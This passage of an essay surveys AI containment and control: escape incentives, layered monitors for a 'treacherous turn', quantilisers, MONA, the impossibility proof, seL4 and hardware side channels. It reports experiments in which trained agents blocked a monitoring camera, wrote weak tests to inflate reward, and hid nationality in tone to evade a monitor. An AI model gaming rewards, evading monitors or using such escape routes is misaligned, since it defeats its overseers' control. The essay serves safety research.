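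They also argue that an AI has to predict the world well to carry out a complicated takeover, so if such an AI is possible, a good enough world model should be too. This doesn't show that people could check the model, or that it would cover enough. The AI needs accurate predictions for only one successful plan, while the defender's model has to cover every plan the AI might try. Finally, they reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but they could still be false.

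A specification can also fail because it uses a poor proxy for harm. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that an AI can satisfy completely, so that it then has no reason to keep optimising. Designers who do this are also changing what the agent stands to gain.

### Making escape not worth the trouble

A loophole is less dangerous if an agent has little to gain by using it. Suppose an AI scores one point for making a million paperclips within a year, and nothing for making more. If it works normally, it has a 95% chance of success, so its expected score is 0.95. It could instead try to escape and take over other factories, but this has only a 10% chance of success, and the operators will shut it down if it fails. Its expected score from trying to escape is then at most 0.10. Without the limit, escaping could score higher. If the AI scored a point for every million paperclips and expected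 to make a billion times as many after a successful escape, its expected score from trying would be 0.1 × 10⁹, or 100 million.

Even with the limit on the score, a barrier that keeps the chance of escape low is useful. If escaping had a 99% chance of success and success made the million paperclips certain, the AI would do better by escaping, because its expected score would be 0.99 instead of the 0.95 it would get by staying. A short deadline also helps, because the agent has to finish any plan before time runs out and can't spend years becoming more capable in secret.

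This reasoning also offers an answer to the nearest unblocked strategy problem. In the happiness story, banning heroin achieved little because cocaine was just as easy to obtain and scored nearly as well. But if each new restriction makes the best remaining route harder, a series of them can eventually make escape too hard for a particular agent. Early systems would be the easiest to restrict. Whether the routes get harder quickly enough depends on the task, and restrictions that prevent long-term or large-scale plans may also prevent useful work. Designers would also have to ensure that the trained agent had the limited goal they intended.

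*Option control*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the ideal case. If none of an AI's options has a non-trivial chance of leading to a takeover, its motives no longer matter for preventing one, though they still matter for getting useful work out of it. If some chance remains, people could offer the AI a reward for cooperating. The reward would have to be large enough to change the AI's choice and small enough to be worth giving. The author thinks meeting both conditions is probably the hardest problem, and is most hopeful about rewards the AI wants sooner than a takeover could provide them.

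Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a broader argument for external limits in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which they define as its ability to change its environment. They expect capability to keep increasing, but think people can prevent that from giving AI dangerous amounts of power. They agree that keeping a "galaxy brain" in a box is a terrifying prospect, but don't expect AI to become meaningfully more capable than people using AI. They predict, for example, that it won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are wrong about persuasion, barriers that depend on people will be weaker than they suppose.

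The methods that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend come mostly from ordinary engineering. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent can access only what it needs for its task. A circuit breaker stops the system when a measurement passes a safe limit, and a fail-safe puts it into a safe state when something goes wrong. Designers can also make actions reversible, and operators can monitor the system and step in when it behaves unexpectedly. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because they expect that person would either approve everything automatically or lose out to competitors who used a less safe method.

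Some developers already confine their agents. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* reports that Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, could access only files in its working folder. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Jules ran each agent in a separate virtual machine, so, according to the article, users did not need to approve individual actions. Approval is unnecessary only if the virtual machine has no flaw that the agent can exploit, and Babcock and colleagues had found critical flaws in such products.

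Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to test AI on less important work before giving it more power. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips quickly broke traffic laws or stole, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Such tests would catch an agent that exploits loopholes openly, but could miss one that behaves well until it has more power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this kind of deception as an engineering problem. For instance, defenders can examine the inside of the system and use AI to detect deception and find software bugs before attackers do.

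### Layers and limited use

Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, bases his design for AI containment on the safety systems of nuclear power stations. It has four levels:

- The AI's design makes dangerous behaviour less likely.
- Monitors shut the AI down at the first sign that it is turning against its operators or improving itself without permission.
- Physical and network isolation keep it from reaching the outside world.
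- Emergency measures try to stop it if it gets out.

The monitors would look for what Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn", when an AI that has seemed cooperative starts to act against its owners. An AI can't hide its thoughts until it has decided to, so operators who can read its reasoning may be able to see that decision for a brief period. Turchin warns that this period could be as short as a millisecond.

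If each of n layers fails independently with probability p, the probability that they all fail together is pⁿ. Three layers that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together only 0.1% of the time. Even poor measures can help if there are enough of them. Turchin calculates that 30 independent measures that each fail 90% of the time would all fail together only about 4.2% of the time.

These figures change a great deal if one event can defeat every layer at once. For example, all the layers might depend on the same operating system, or one administrator might be able to turn them all off. If c is the probability of such an event, and the layers otherwise fail independently, the probability that they all fail is c + (1 − c)pⁿ. The table shows the results when each layer fails 10% of the time without such an event.

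| Layers | No shared cause | 2% chance of a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 1% | about 3.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | about 2.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | about 2.0% |

With three layers, a 2% chance of a shared cause of failure makes total failure about 21 times as likely. Adding a fourth layer hardly helps, but halving the chance of a shared cause to 1% would reduce the risk of total failure to about 1.1%.

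Turchin recommends layers of protection that work in different ways and act at different stages of an accident. He gives Chernobyl as an example of what can go wrong without them. The reactor had no concrete containment building, and the operators had switched off its emergency generators. The emergency control rods, which should have stopped the reaction, briefly made it stronger.

He also reports Yudkowsky's objection to multiplying the probabilities of separate stages, raised in a discussion of cryonics, the freezing of bodies for possible revival. An agent with enough "optimization power" may get through every stage, or find a route that avoids them all. The agent's ability is then a shared cause of failure. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an agent is fairly weak, so that each layer has a 5% chance of failing against it, and a 10% chance that it is much stronger, so that each layer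 has a 55% chance of failing. Each layer still fails 10% of the time on average, so multiplying the results of separate tests would give a 0.1% chance that three layers all fail. The actual chance is 0.9 × 0.05³ + 0.1 × 0.55³, or about 1.7%.

Operators can reduce the total risk by using the AI less often. If each use has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of getting through 1,000 uses safely is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. After 10,000 uses it falls to about 37%. Turchin therefore suggests reserving the most capable AI for a few important questions. For example, the AI might write a simpler program that searches for new drugs, which the operators could then run as often as they liked. The calculation assumes the risk of each use stays the same, so it doesn't apply to an AI that learns about its barriers with each use.

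Turchin makes what he calls an intuitive bet that AI about as capable as ten people working together could be both useful and safe, while AI equivalent to more than 1,000 people would break most of the defences. He doesn't claim that his design would contain a superintelligence, and he expects any containment system to fail eventually if millions of AIs run for many years. He also worries that a good containment system could encourage its owners to do more dangerous experiments, just as wearing helmets may lead motorcyclists to ride faster.

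### Delaying a failure

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, develop a related worry into an argument against safety measures. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be wrong to give it to her, because the chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling, so she may die instead of breaking a few bones.

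Their argument about AI has four premises:

- A serious AI safety failure will happen. They suggest defining this as an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
- Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at its first failure.
- We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

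If all four are true, we shouldn't adopt the safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to every precaution. Sterilising surgical instruments, for instance, doesn't obviously lead to more dangerous instruments.

An optimist could argue that failure is not certain, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices. They also think the last steps towards perfect safety are the hardest, just as hitting the exact centre of a dartboard is much harder than hitting the board. If more capable AI improved both safety and its own ability to cause harm, the balance would fluctuate, and a short period when safety fell behind could be disastrous.

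How reliable a barrier has to be depends on how much worse a delayed failure would be. Suppose a failure today would cause 10 units of harm, and a barrier would delay it until it caused 100. If the failure is certain either way, the barrier makes things ten times worse. If the barrier has a 95% chance of preventing the failure, the expected harm is 0.05 × 100 = 5, so it is worth having. The break-even point is 90%, but it rises to 99.999% if the delayed failure would cause a million units of harm.

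The proofs in this section weaken the claim about perfection, because a solved game doesn't become harder to defend as the opponent improves. But fallible people still have to guard the keys and write the specifications. Turchin's limit on use also challenges the first premise, because a barrier that only has to hold for a few short runs may never fail.

Another reply is to accept that AI will fail but limit the damage, like putting a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues, who classify containment as this kind of measure, answer that damage is usually harder to undo than to cause, and that limiting it may delay the failure until AI is more powerful. But they accept that some measures could be worthwhile even if the climber gets higher. Handles fixed to the rock, for example, would make a fall less likely and let her slow down if she fell.

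Others object that the argument looks only at the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and we can protect only the village. Protecting it makes the first successful attack larger, but it still saves 2,000 lives. Cappelen and colleagues agree that we should protect the village, but they doubt that AI disasters are as certain or as independent as these attacks, since a small disaster might lead people to take precautions that prevent a larger one. They acknowledge that people might learn more from a larger first failure, or that the benefits of AI might outweigh even a catastrophe, but they find both possibilities too speculative to rely on.

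The third premise depends on what developers do with a barrier. A better sandbox doesn't make a model more powerful if the company keeps running the same one. But if the company treats the sandbox as permission to run a much stronger model, the sandbox has led to a more capable agent, which it then has to contain.

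## The case for building agents that do not search for weaknesses

A better sandbox leaves an agent's incentive to escape unchanged. Developers could instead try to build an agent that has nothing to gain from exploiting a weakness, or that doesn't search hard enough to find one. Yudkowsky's omni test sets a similar aim but doesn't provide a design. Other researchers have proposed several designs and tested a few on small tasks.

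### Agents that want a high score

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that many proposals for safe AI give the AI a reason to exploit the system that evaluates it. In these proposals, an actor suggests plans, a grader scores them, and the designers try to make the actor want the highest score. Suppose the designers want diamonds, so the grader estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. If the training works perfectly, the actor will want a high estimate, which it can get with a plan that makes a lot of diamonds or with one that causes the grader to overestimate. An actor that searches widely enough will probably find a plan of the second kind, and will prefer it if it scores higher.

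Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One wants to work hard, while the other wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard. They behave alike when they are young. As the second child gets cleverer, he realises that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and rates plans that involve the gym more highly, so he spends more time there. The first child could notice the same thing, but it would be no use to him because it wouldn't help him work harder.

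The more plans an agent compares, the more the grader's mistakes are likely to inflate the top plan's score, a problem known as the optimiser's curse. Someone choosing between three projects has this problem only mildly. Suppose all the plans are equally good, and the grader's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the top score will be about 1.5 points too high with 10 plans, 3.2 with 1,000 and 4.9 with a million. The error could be far larger if some plans make the grader fail altogether, for instance by confusing a human grader.

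Turner objects to agents whose goal is a grader's score itself. Such an agent doesn't have to tamper with the grader, because a plan can fool a grader that is working exactly as designed. He doesn't object to using a grader in training if the result is an agent that wants diamonds.

Turner argues that judging a plan stops being easier than inventing one when the actor knows how the grader works and designs plans to fool it. If so, designers cannot rely on that advantage to improve the grader as the actor improves. He also thinks the problem would be just as bad for a simple goal, such as planting flowers, which suggests to him that the design causes it, rather than the difficulty of defining what people want.

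This is a good reason to prefer an agent that wants diamonds to one that wants a high score, but it doesn't give us a way to train the first kind. The agent would also need its own idea of what a diamond is, and that idea could be wrong. Turner accepts that such an agent could still go wrong in other ways.

### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed limiting how hard the agent searches. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her design, which she calls a quantilizer. It works as follows:

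1. Designers choose a base distribution that they trust, which gives a probability to each possible action. It might reflect how likely a person would be to take that action.
2. The agent ranks the actions by how well it expects them to score.
3. It keeps the best fraction q of the distribution and picks from it at random, in proportion to the original probabilities.

If q is 100%, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q gets smaller, it behaves more like a maximiser.

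Suppose a hospital manager has to shorten a waiting list and is equally likely to take any of a million actions. One of them is to delete the patients' records, which shortens the list more than any other. A maximiser would delete the records. A quantiliser with q = 1% would pick at random from the 10,000 highest-scoring actions, so it would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of deleting them. This is 100 times the manager's own chance, but still small.

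The same reasoning works for any harm. Let γ(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution. The quantiliser discards the lower-scoring actions and multiplies the probabilities of the rest by 1/q, so its probability of taking action a is at most γ(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm that action does, and is never negative, then:

expected harm from the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the base distribution

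Designers don't need to know what c is, so the limit covers harms nobody has thought of, unlike a list of forbidden actions. But the risk adds up over many decisions. The table shows the limits for a harm with a one-in-a-million chance per decision under the base distribution.

| q | Highest chance per decision | Highest chance over 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 0.1% |
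| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | about 1% |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | about 10% |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | about 63% |

These figures assume that one decision is enough to cause the harm, and that earlier decisions don't make it more likely. If the harm instead takes six particular actions in a row, and the agent quantilises each action separately with q = 10%, each can become 10 times as likely, so the whole sequence can become a million times as likely. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. An agent could avoid this multiplication by choosing a complete plan at once, but then it would benefit from only one round of selection.

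Quantilising is a way of settling for a good enough plan. A common objection to agents that settle is that building a maximiser might be the easiest way for them to reach their target. MIRI replies that a quantiliser would be unlikely to do this if the plan has very low probability under the base distribution.

According to a comment on *Explained simply quantilizers*, Taylor's most important result is that no other method can score higher than quantilization with the same worst-case guarantee, if designers know only that the base distribution has a limited expected harm. *When to use quantilization* compares a quantilizer with an agent that maximises a mixture of its score and how typical its action is. Such an agent tends to settle on a single action, and there is no limit on how much hidden harm that action could do.

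*When to use quantilization* also points out that the guarantee assumes the score leaves out only harms. Suppose the hospital manager sometimes rings patients to ask how they are and finds one who needs urgent treatment. The calls don't shorten the list, so a quantiliser might never make them, and patients could be worse off even though the quantiliser has done nothing unusual.

### Tests on language models

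Of the systems that have been tested, I expect a quantiliser to most resemble best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and a second model picks the one it scores highest.

Best-of-N sampling can pick a harmful answer only if the model writes it in one of the N samples, so selection makes that answer at most N times as likely as it is in a single sample. Best-of-100 therefore has the same upper limit on harm as a quantiliser with q = 1%.

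*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how strengthening this kind of selection can improve the true quality of the answers at first and then make it worse, as the selection starts to favour the scoring model's mistakes. The paper recommends stopping near the turning point, which is practical to find when there is only one. But operators still need a way to measure true quality, which they may not have for tasks they can't judge themselves.

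*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) changes the score instead, by subtracting a penalty when an answer looks untypical of the model. The reasoning is that the scoring model is reliable only on typical answers. The paper's experiments use mathematics and reasoning problems. For the method to work, the penalty must be small for ordinary answers and large for strange ones. This makes the penalty a kind of grader too, and a strong enough search could also find its mistakes.

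### The boxed myopic agent

A different approach lets the agent search as hard as it can but makes the outside world useless to it. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe an agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. The agent is myopic, meaning it tries to maximise only the current episode's rewards. If the operator presses a button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn nothing.

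Suppose the agent thinks of a way to persuade the operator to help it take over a factory. The operator can't do anything about the factory until the door opens. By then the agent's rewards for the episode are fixed, so it has no reason to try, even if it knows how to succeed.

This approach still depends on the room keeping information in during the episode. If the agent could send a radio signal, and someone outside could use it to raise the agent's reward, the agent would have a reason to send one. Cohen and colleagues designed the room to block every known way for information to get out, but Lampson's difficulty in listing every channel also applies to the room.

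The agent could also be wrong about where its rewards come from. It might believe that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, rather than the number the operator typed. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, both beliefs fit everything the agent has seen. An agent with the wrong belief could try to trick the operator into starting a process, after leaving the room, that would eventually change the number in memory.

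To discourage the dangerous belief, Cohen and colleagues make the agent favour models of the world that need little memory to predict an episode. They expect a model that tracks both the room and the outside world to need more memory than one that tracks only the room. Their results depend on three main assumptions:

- The agent's initial set of possible models includes a correct model of the world and of a human mentor, who sometimes chooses its actions for it.
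- Any sufficiently accurate model that links the agent's rewards to the outside effects of its current actions needs more memory than a correct model.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

Under the first assumption, they prove that the agent asks the mentor for help less and less often and eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. Under all three assumptions, they prove that the agent will probably, from some episode onwards, plan only with models that give it no reason to influence the outside world. They can bring this probability as close to 1 as they like by making the memory penalty more severe.

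We can't tell from the theorem when that episode will come, so the agent could be dangerous before then. Nobody could run the agent anyway, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. Cohen and colleagues hope that designers of practical systems can borrow its structure. Their evidence for the second assumption is only loosely related to what they need to show. They report that among the better-performing agents on a public leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory.

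### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply a similar idea to systems that developers can already train. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards, and an action gets credit for the rewards that come after it. If an early action sets up a later exploit, training therefore encourages both. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It gives each action credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the action seems for the rest of the task. If r is the immediate reward and A is the approval, the two methods maximise different quantities at step i:

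- Ordinary training: rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + rᵢ₊₂ + …
- MONA: rᵢ + Aᵢ

The agent can still learn a long plan, but only if the overseer can see why each step is a good idea before seeing how the plan turns out.

In one test, an agent on a small grid earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera monitored the hole and ended the game after the first box, but the agent could block the camera with a box and then push two boxes in. Blocking the camera earned nothing in itself, but ordinary training credited that move with the extra point that followed, so the agent learned to do it. An agent trained with MONA pushed in only one box, as the designers intended.

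The other two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. In the first, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were correct but so easy that even a bad program could pass them. The ordinarily trained model earned a higher reward than the one trained with MONA, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests.

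In the second, the model had to decide on loan applications without considering nationality. It first rewrote each application to leave nationality out, then decided from the new version alone. The researchers had invented the data so that cash flow matched the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality matched it every time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in its tone. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor checking for mentions of nationality hardly ever detected this. With MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality made no difference to its decisions.

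The protection failed when approval depended on results. Farquhar and colleagues let a fixed copy of the model finish each loan decision and used the outcome as the approval. The model being trained went back to hinting at nationality, because the copy responded to the hints.

MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that take only one step. In the programming test, the model could still write a program that hard-coded the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to manipulate whoever approves its current action.

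Heath (2026) revisited the camera test in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. In the original data, agents with ordinary training exploited the camera 91.5% of the time, while those trained with MONA never did. Heath then replaced the perfect approval signal with one learned from examples, which is closer to what developers would have in practice. The best of these agents never exploited the camera either, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the original MONA agent. Heath blames the short training runs, which had at most 3,072 steps compared with about a million in the original. An agent that rarely finishes its task may be too incompetent to exploit anything, so the result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

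### What the designs cost

An agent that can't use plans its overseers don't understand will also miss some very good plans. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to experts and turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had great difficulty finding that move. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, preferring better monitoring, but thought more capable systems might need MONA.

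Quantilisers have a similar problem. Suppose a person would have only a one-in-a-billion chance of finding a cure for a disease. For a quantiliser to have a good chance of finding it, q would have to be close to one in a billion. The guarantee would then be worthless against a harm that a person would have a one-in-a-million chance of causing, because a billion times that chance is far above 1. Quantilisers are therefore better suited to tasks where doing somewhat better than people is enough.

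They also depend heavily on the base distribution. Ryan Carey's *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (2019) states that the method needs good enough demonstrations. If one programmer in 100 would weaken a test to make a program pass, a quantiliser with q = 1% might do it every time. The guarantee therefore gets weaker the more often people take a harmful shortcut. A very accurate model of a person causes a different problem, because if the person's next action is almost certain, the quantiliser has hardly any others to choose from.

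Training might also produce a stronger optimiser than the designers intended. *Risks from Learned Optimization* warned that a trained system may search for ways to achieve a goal of its own. MONA removes the reward for setting up exploits over several steps, but Farquhar and colleagues don't claim that the trained agent will never use them. Their follow-up, *MONA three month later*, reports that MONA successfully retrained an agent that had already learned to block the camera. It also says that MONA doesn't directly address goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that fits its training but leads to unintended behaviour in new situations.

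How to train a quantiliser is also an open problem, according to a reply to a reader of Forethought's newsletter. Even if someone trained one, it might notice that it could score higher by always choosing the best action, and stop choosing at random. But *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* describes a kind of goal that it claims would make an agent want to keep choosing at random, however intelligent it became.

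Developers would still need a barrier while they tested whether any of these methods had worked.

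## What can be proved about a barrier, and what the proof leaves out

Ideally, a defender would prove that an agent has no way out. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021) that nobody can do this even in principle. Their argument relies on a theorem from the 1930s about what computers can decide. The mathematics is correct, but it rules out less than the title suggests, and engineers have already proved strong claims about a few real operating systems and compilers.

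### Why no program can recognise all harm

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no program can do this correctly for every program and input.

Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a perfect harm checker. Given any program and its data, the checker always finishes, and it answers "yes" if running the program would harm people and "no" if it wouldn't. They then derive a contradiction:

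1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and then, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
3. Running T can't hurt anyone, because T is isolated from the outside world. HaltHarm therefore causes harm if T stops, and only then.
4. Give HaltHarm to the checker. A "yes" means that T stops, and a "no" means that it runs forever.

The checker would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I. Since that is impossible, the checker can't exist.

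Alfonseca and colleagues call an AI containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict it will harm people, and lets it act otherwise. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program a computer can run, and conclude that no such strategy exists.

The contradiction arises only because the checker has to be right about every program. If a checker could also return "don't know", operators could run only the programs it classifies as safe. It would reject some harmless programs, but it could reject every harmful one. This doesn't count as containment under the paper's definition, which requires the strategy to allow everything harmless. Someone worried about a catastrophe might still accept such a checker, as long as it approved enough useful programs.

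Real computers also have limited memory, so the halting theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. A computer with n bits of memory and no outside input has only 2ⁿ possible states. If it runs for more than 2ⁿ steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. But even a single kilobyte, which is 8,192 bits, has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, far too many to go through.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how hard prediction is in practice with busy beavers, the abstract programs that write the most symbols before stopping, among all programs with the same number of internal states. In 2016 nobody knew which five-state program this was, because about 40 candidates seemed to run forever and nobody could prove that they did. One six-state program does stop, but only after more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case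 with a computer-checked proof, so a problem that no program can solve in general may still be solvable in the cases that matter to us.

### An enclosure that doesn't predict

A barrier can also limit what a program affects without predicting what it will do. Take a simple sandbox in which a program may change only memory slots 1,000 to 1,999. Before every write, the sandbox checks the slot number and stops the program if the number is outside that range. We can prove in two steps that the program never changes any other slot:

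- At the start, the program hasn't changed anything.
- If it has changed nothing outside the range after n steps, the next step either writes inside the range, writes nothing or gets blocked. So it has changed nothing outside the range after n + 1 steps.

This argument doesn't depend on what the program computes, so it holds for a calculator and a superintelligence. It also doesn't conflict with the theorem. Rice's theorem, a more general result that Alfonseca and colleagues cite, applies only to properties that some programs have and others lack. Every program in the sandbox leaves the other slots alone, so there is nothing to decide. The defender has to understand the sandbox, whose code could be very short, but not the program inside it.

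The impossibility proof itself depends on an enclosure like this one, since its third step assumes that T is harmless because it is isolated. The assumption is fair for a Turing machine, a mathematical abstraction with nothing to act on. A real computer has side channels, so the defender has to find out how closely the computer can match the abstraction.

Another option is to admit only programs that come with a proof of safety, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose. Alfonseca and colleagues object that verification works only for very restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence would use a general programming language and powerful sensors, and would take the state of the world as its input. The objection about languages is weak. No method can verify every program in a general language, but people can write a particular program so that a proof is possible, and they have done so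 in C, a widely used general language.

The objection about the world is much stronger. An AI that helps with epidemics or climate change has to send something out of its box, and a proof about memory slots doesn't establish whether its advice is harmful.

Alfonseca and colleagues also claim less in their discussion than in their title. They say that we can't use one AI to guarantee zero catastrophic risk from another. They accept that people use smartphones every day without such a guarantee and still trust them for practical purposes, but they doubt that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence.

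### The seL4 kernel

The best-known real enclosure with a proof is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is a very small kernel, the part of an operating system that has full control of the machine and decides which programs can use which memory and devices. Its developers proved that seL4's C code behaves exactly as a written specification requires, which rules out several common flaws, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. They also proved that the kernel prevents one program from changing or reading another's data without permission.

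According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which is written directly in the processor's instructions. The original proof covered 7,500 lines of the C. It left out the assembly code and the other 1,200 lines of C, which start the machine up. The proof was 200,000 lines long, about 27 for each line of C it covered. People wrote it by hand and a computer checked it.

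The whole project took about 25 person-years, including research and new tools. In a summary of the original seL4 paper, Lin puts the proof at about 11 person-years, five times the 2.2 spent writing the C code. Most of the work went into invariants, conditions that must stay true after every operation, like "nothing outside the range has changed" in the sandbox. The kernel was about as fast as the fastest unverified kernels of its type, so the proof hardly reduced its speed.

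*Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), gives a slightly higher figure of 27 person-years for 9,300 lines, or about 340 lines per person-year. At that rate, verifying a million-line graphics driver of the kind that advanced AI needs would take around 2,900 person-years. The actual effort would probably be greater, because ARIA notes that proof effort has scaled poorly with system size. Proving the whole enclosure around a modern AI system by hand was therefore infeasible.

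The defender can instead verify a small kernel and use it to confine everything else, including the driver. Hardware would then have to limit which memory the graphics chip can reach, and the proof would have to assume that this limit works.

The first seL4 proof assumed that the hardware, assembly code, start-up code and compiler were correct. The compiler translates C into machine instructions, and according to the seL4 website, an automatic tool now verifies its output, so the proof no longer assumes that the compiler is correct. People still review the assembly code, start-up code and cache handling by hand, and flaws could remain there.

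seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* makes the case that a list of assumptions is an advantage. Someone who wants to trust the kernel can examine a few small pieces instead of thousands of lines. This helps, provided the list is complete and someone does examine them. Trustworthy Systems adds that users may expect things of the kernel that no one has proved. Covert channels are an example, because the model of the machine in the proof may be too coarse to show them.

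### Attacking and testing verified software

DARPA, the US military's research agency, had hackers attack verified software in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which ran from 2012 to 2017. Engineers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter, then that of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot. They used seL4 to keep the parts of the system separate and wrote other critical code in languages that exclude certain flaws.

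An article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation reports that a team of hackers could at first have taken over the helicopter almost as easily as someone's home Wi-Fi. After the engineers rebuilt key parts, the hackers had six weeks with it and more access to its network than a real attacker could expect, but they couldn't break out or disrupt its operation. This test is closer to AI containment than most security tests, because the attackers started with access that an outsider would have had to gain.

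In August 2021 DARPA let hackers at the DEF CON conference attack the quadcopter. Gernot (2021) announced on the seL4 mailing list that the kernel had "defeated the hackers comprehensively". He was reporting on his own side's work, though, and gave no details of who tried or for how long.

If the seL4 proof is right and its assumptions hold, giving attackers six weeks instead of six minutes won't help them against the kernel. The hackers' failure is therefore mainly evidence about what the proof left out, such as the hardware, the configuration and the unverified code. Those parts could still have flaws that the hackers missed. DARPA (2025) also reports that the exercises exposed weaknesses that engineers could then fix, so testing was still necessary despite the proofs.

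Kathleen Fisher, who founded the programme, thinks the method can protect systems that already exist. In a talk summary in *Formal Methods at Scale*, she compares this to strengthening an old building against earthquakes. An operator could similarly leave most of an AI system's software unchanged and put verified barriers between its parts.

CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a proof that the machine instructions it produces do the same thing as the original program. According to ARIA, this took six person-years and roughly 100,000 lines of proof. Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested CompCert alongside other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs, which they compiled in several ways and ran. If two compiled versions of a program gave different results, at least one compiler had made a mistake.

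They found such errors in every other compiler they tested. Earlier versions of CompCert had errors too, but outside the part the proof covered. The seL4 website quotes them as finding none in the version under development in early 2011, after about six years of processor time. Random programs are a weaker test than an adversary, but they found errors in the other compilers. The proof thus removed a kind of error that years of ordinary testing by large teams had missed in other compilers.

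### Flaws at the edge of the proof

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues had more success in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They examined three verified systems, each of which makes several computers behave like one. By reading and testing the code, they found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

Eleven of the bugs were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and network. Three were in the specifications and two in the verification tools. The study found none in the protocols that had been proved correct.

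An optimiser looking for a way out would gain nothing by attacking the protocols, so it would put all its effort into the edges. Defenders can concentrate there too. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that tests only the edges, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. But defenders who rely on testing are again looking for flaws one at a time.

Almost every software proof assumes that the hardware works correctly. Two discoveries showed that ordinary chips don't always behave as programmers assume. One is Rowhammer, an electrical fault in memory chips that researchers described in 2014. Heavy use of some memory cells can change the contents of neighbouring cells. In the sandbox above, a slot outside the range could therefore change even if every write passed the check.

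Spectre, which researchers disclosed in 2018, is a family of weaknesses in how processors save time by starting work before they know whether they will need it. Processors discard the results they don't need, but the work can still affect the timing of later operations, and a program might use these effects to infer data that it isn't allowed to read. In each case the proof is still valid, but the machine it describes differs slightly from the real one. The builder of Arbital's password machine made the same mistake about timing.

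ARIA wants to extend proofs downwards from source code to machine instructions, and eventually to circuits. It argues that an attacker can still operate in any layer below the verified one. A major difficulty is that manufacturers usually describe a processor's intended behaviour in hundreds of pages of ambiguous prose, so engineers have to write a precise version before they can prove anything.

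Even a proof that extended down to the circuits would cover only some attacks. ARIA believes defenders have the fundamental advantage in "pure cyber", meaning attacks carried out only by sending bits through wires. This excludes tricking people, exploiting badly configured systems, tampering with suppliers and using physical side channels. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so the excluded attacks account for well over half. If proofs made pure cyberattacks impossible, attackers would presumably put more effort into the others.

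### Proofs about the world

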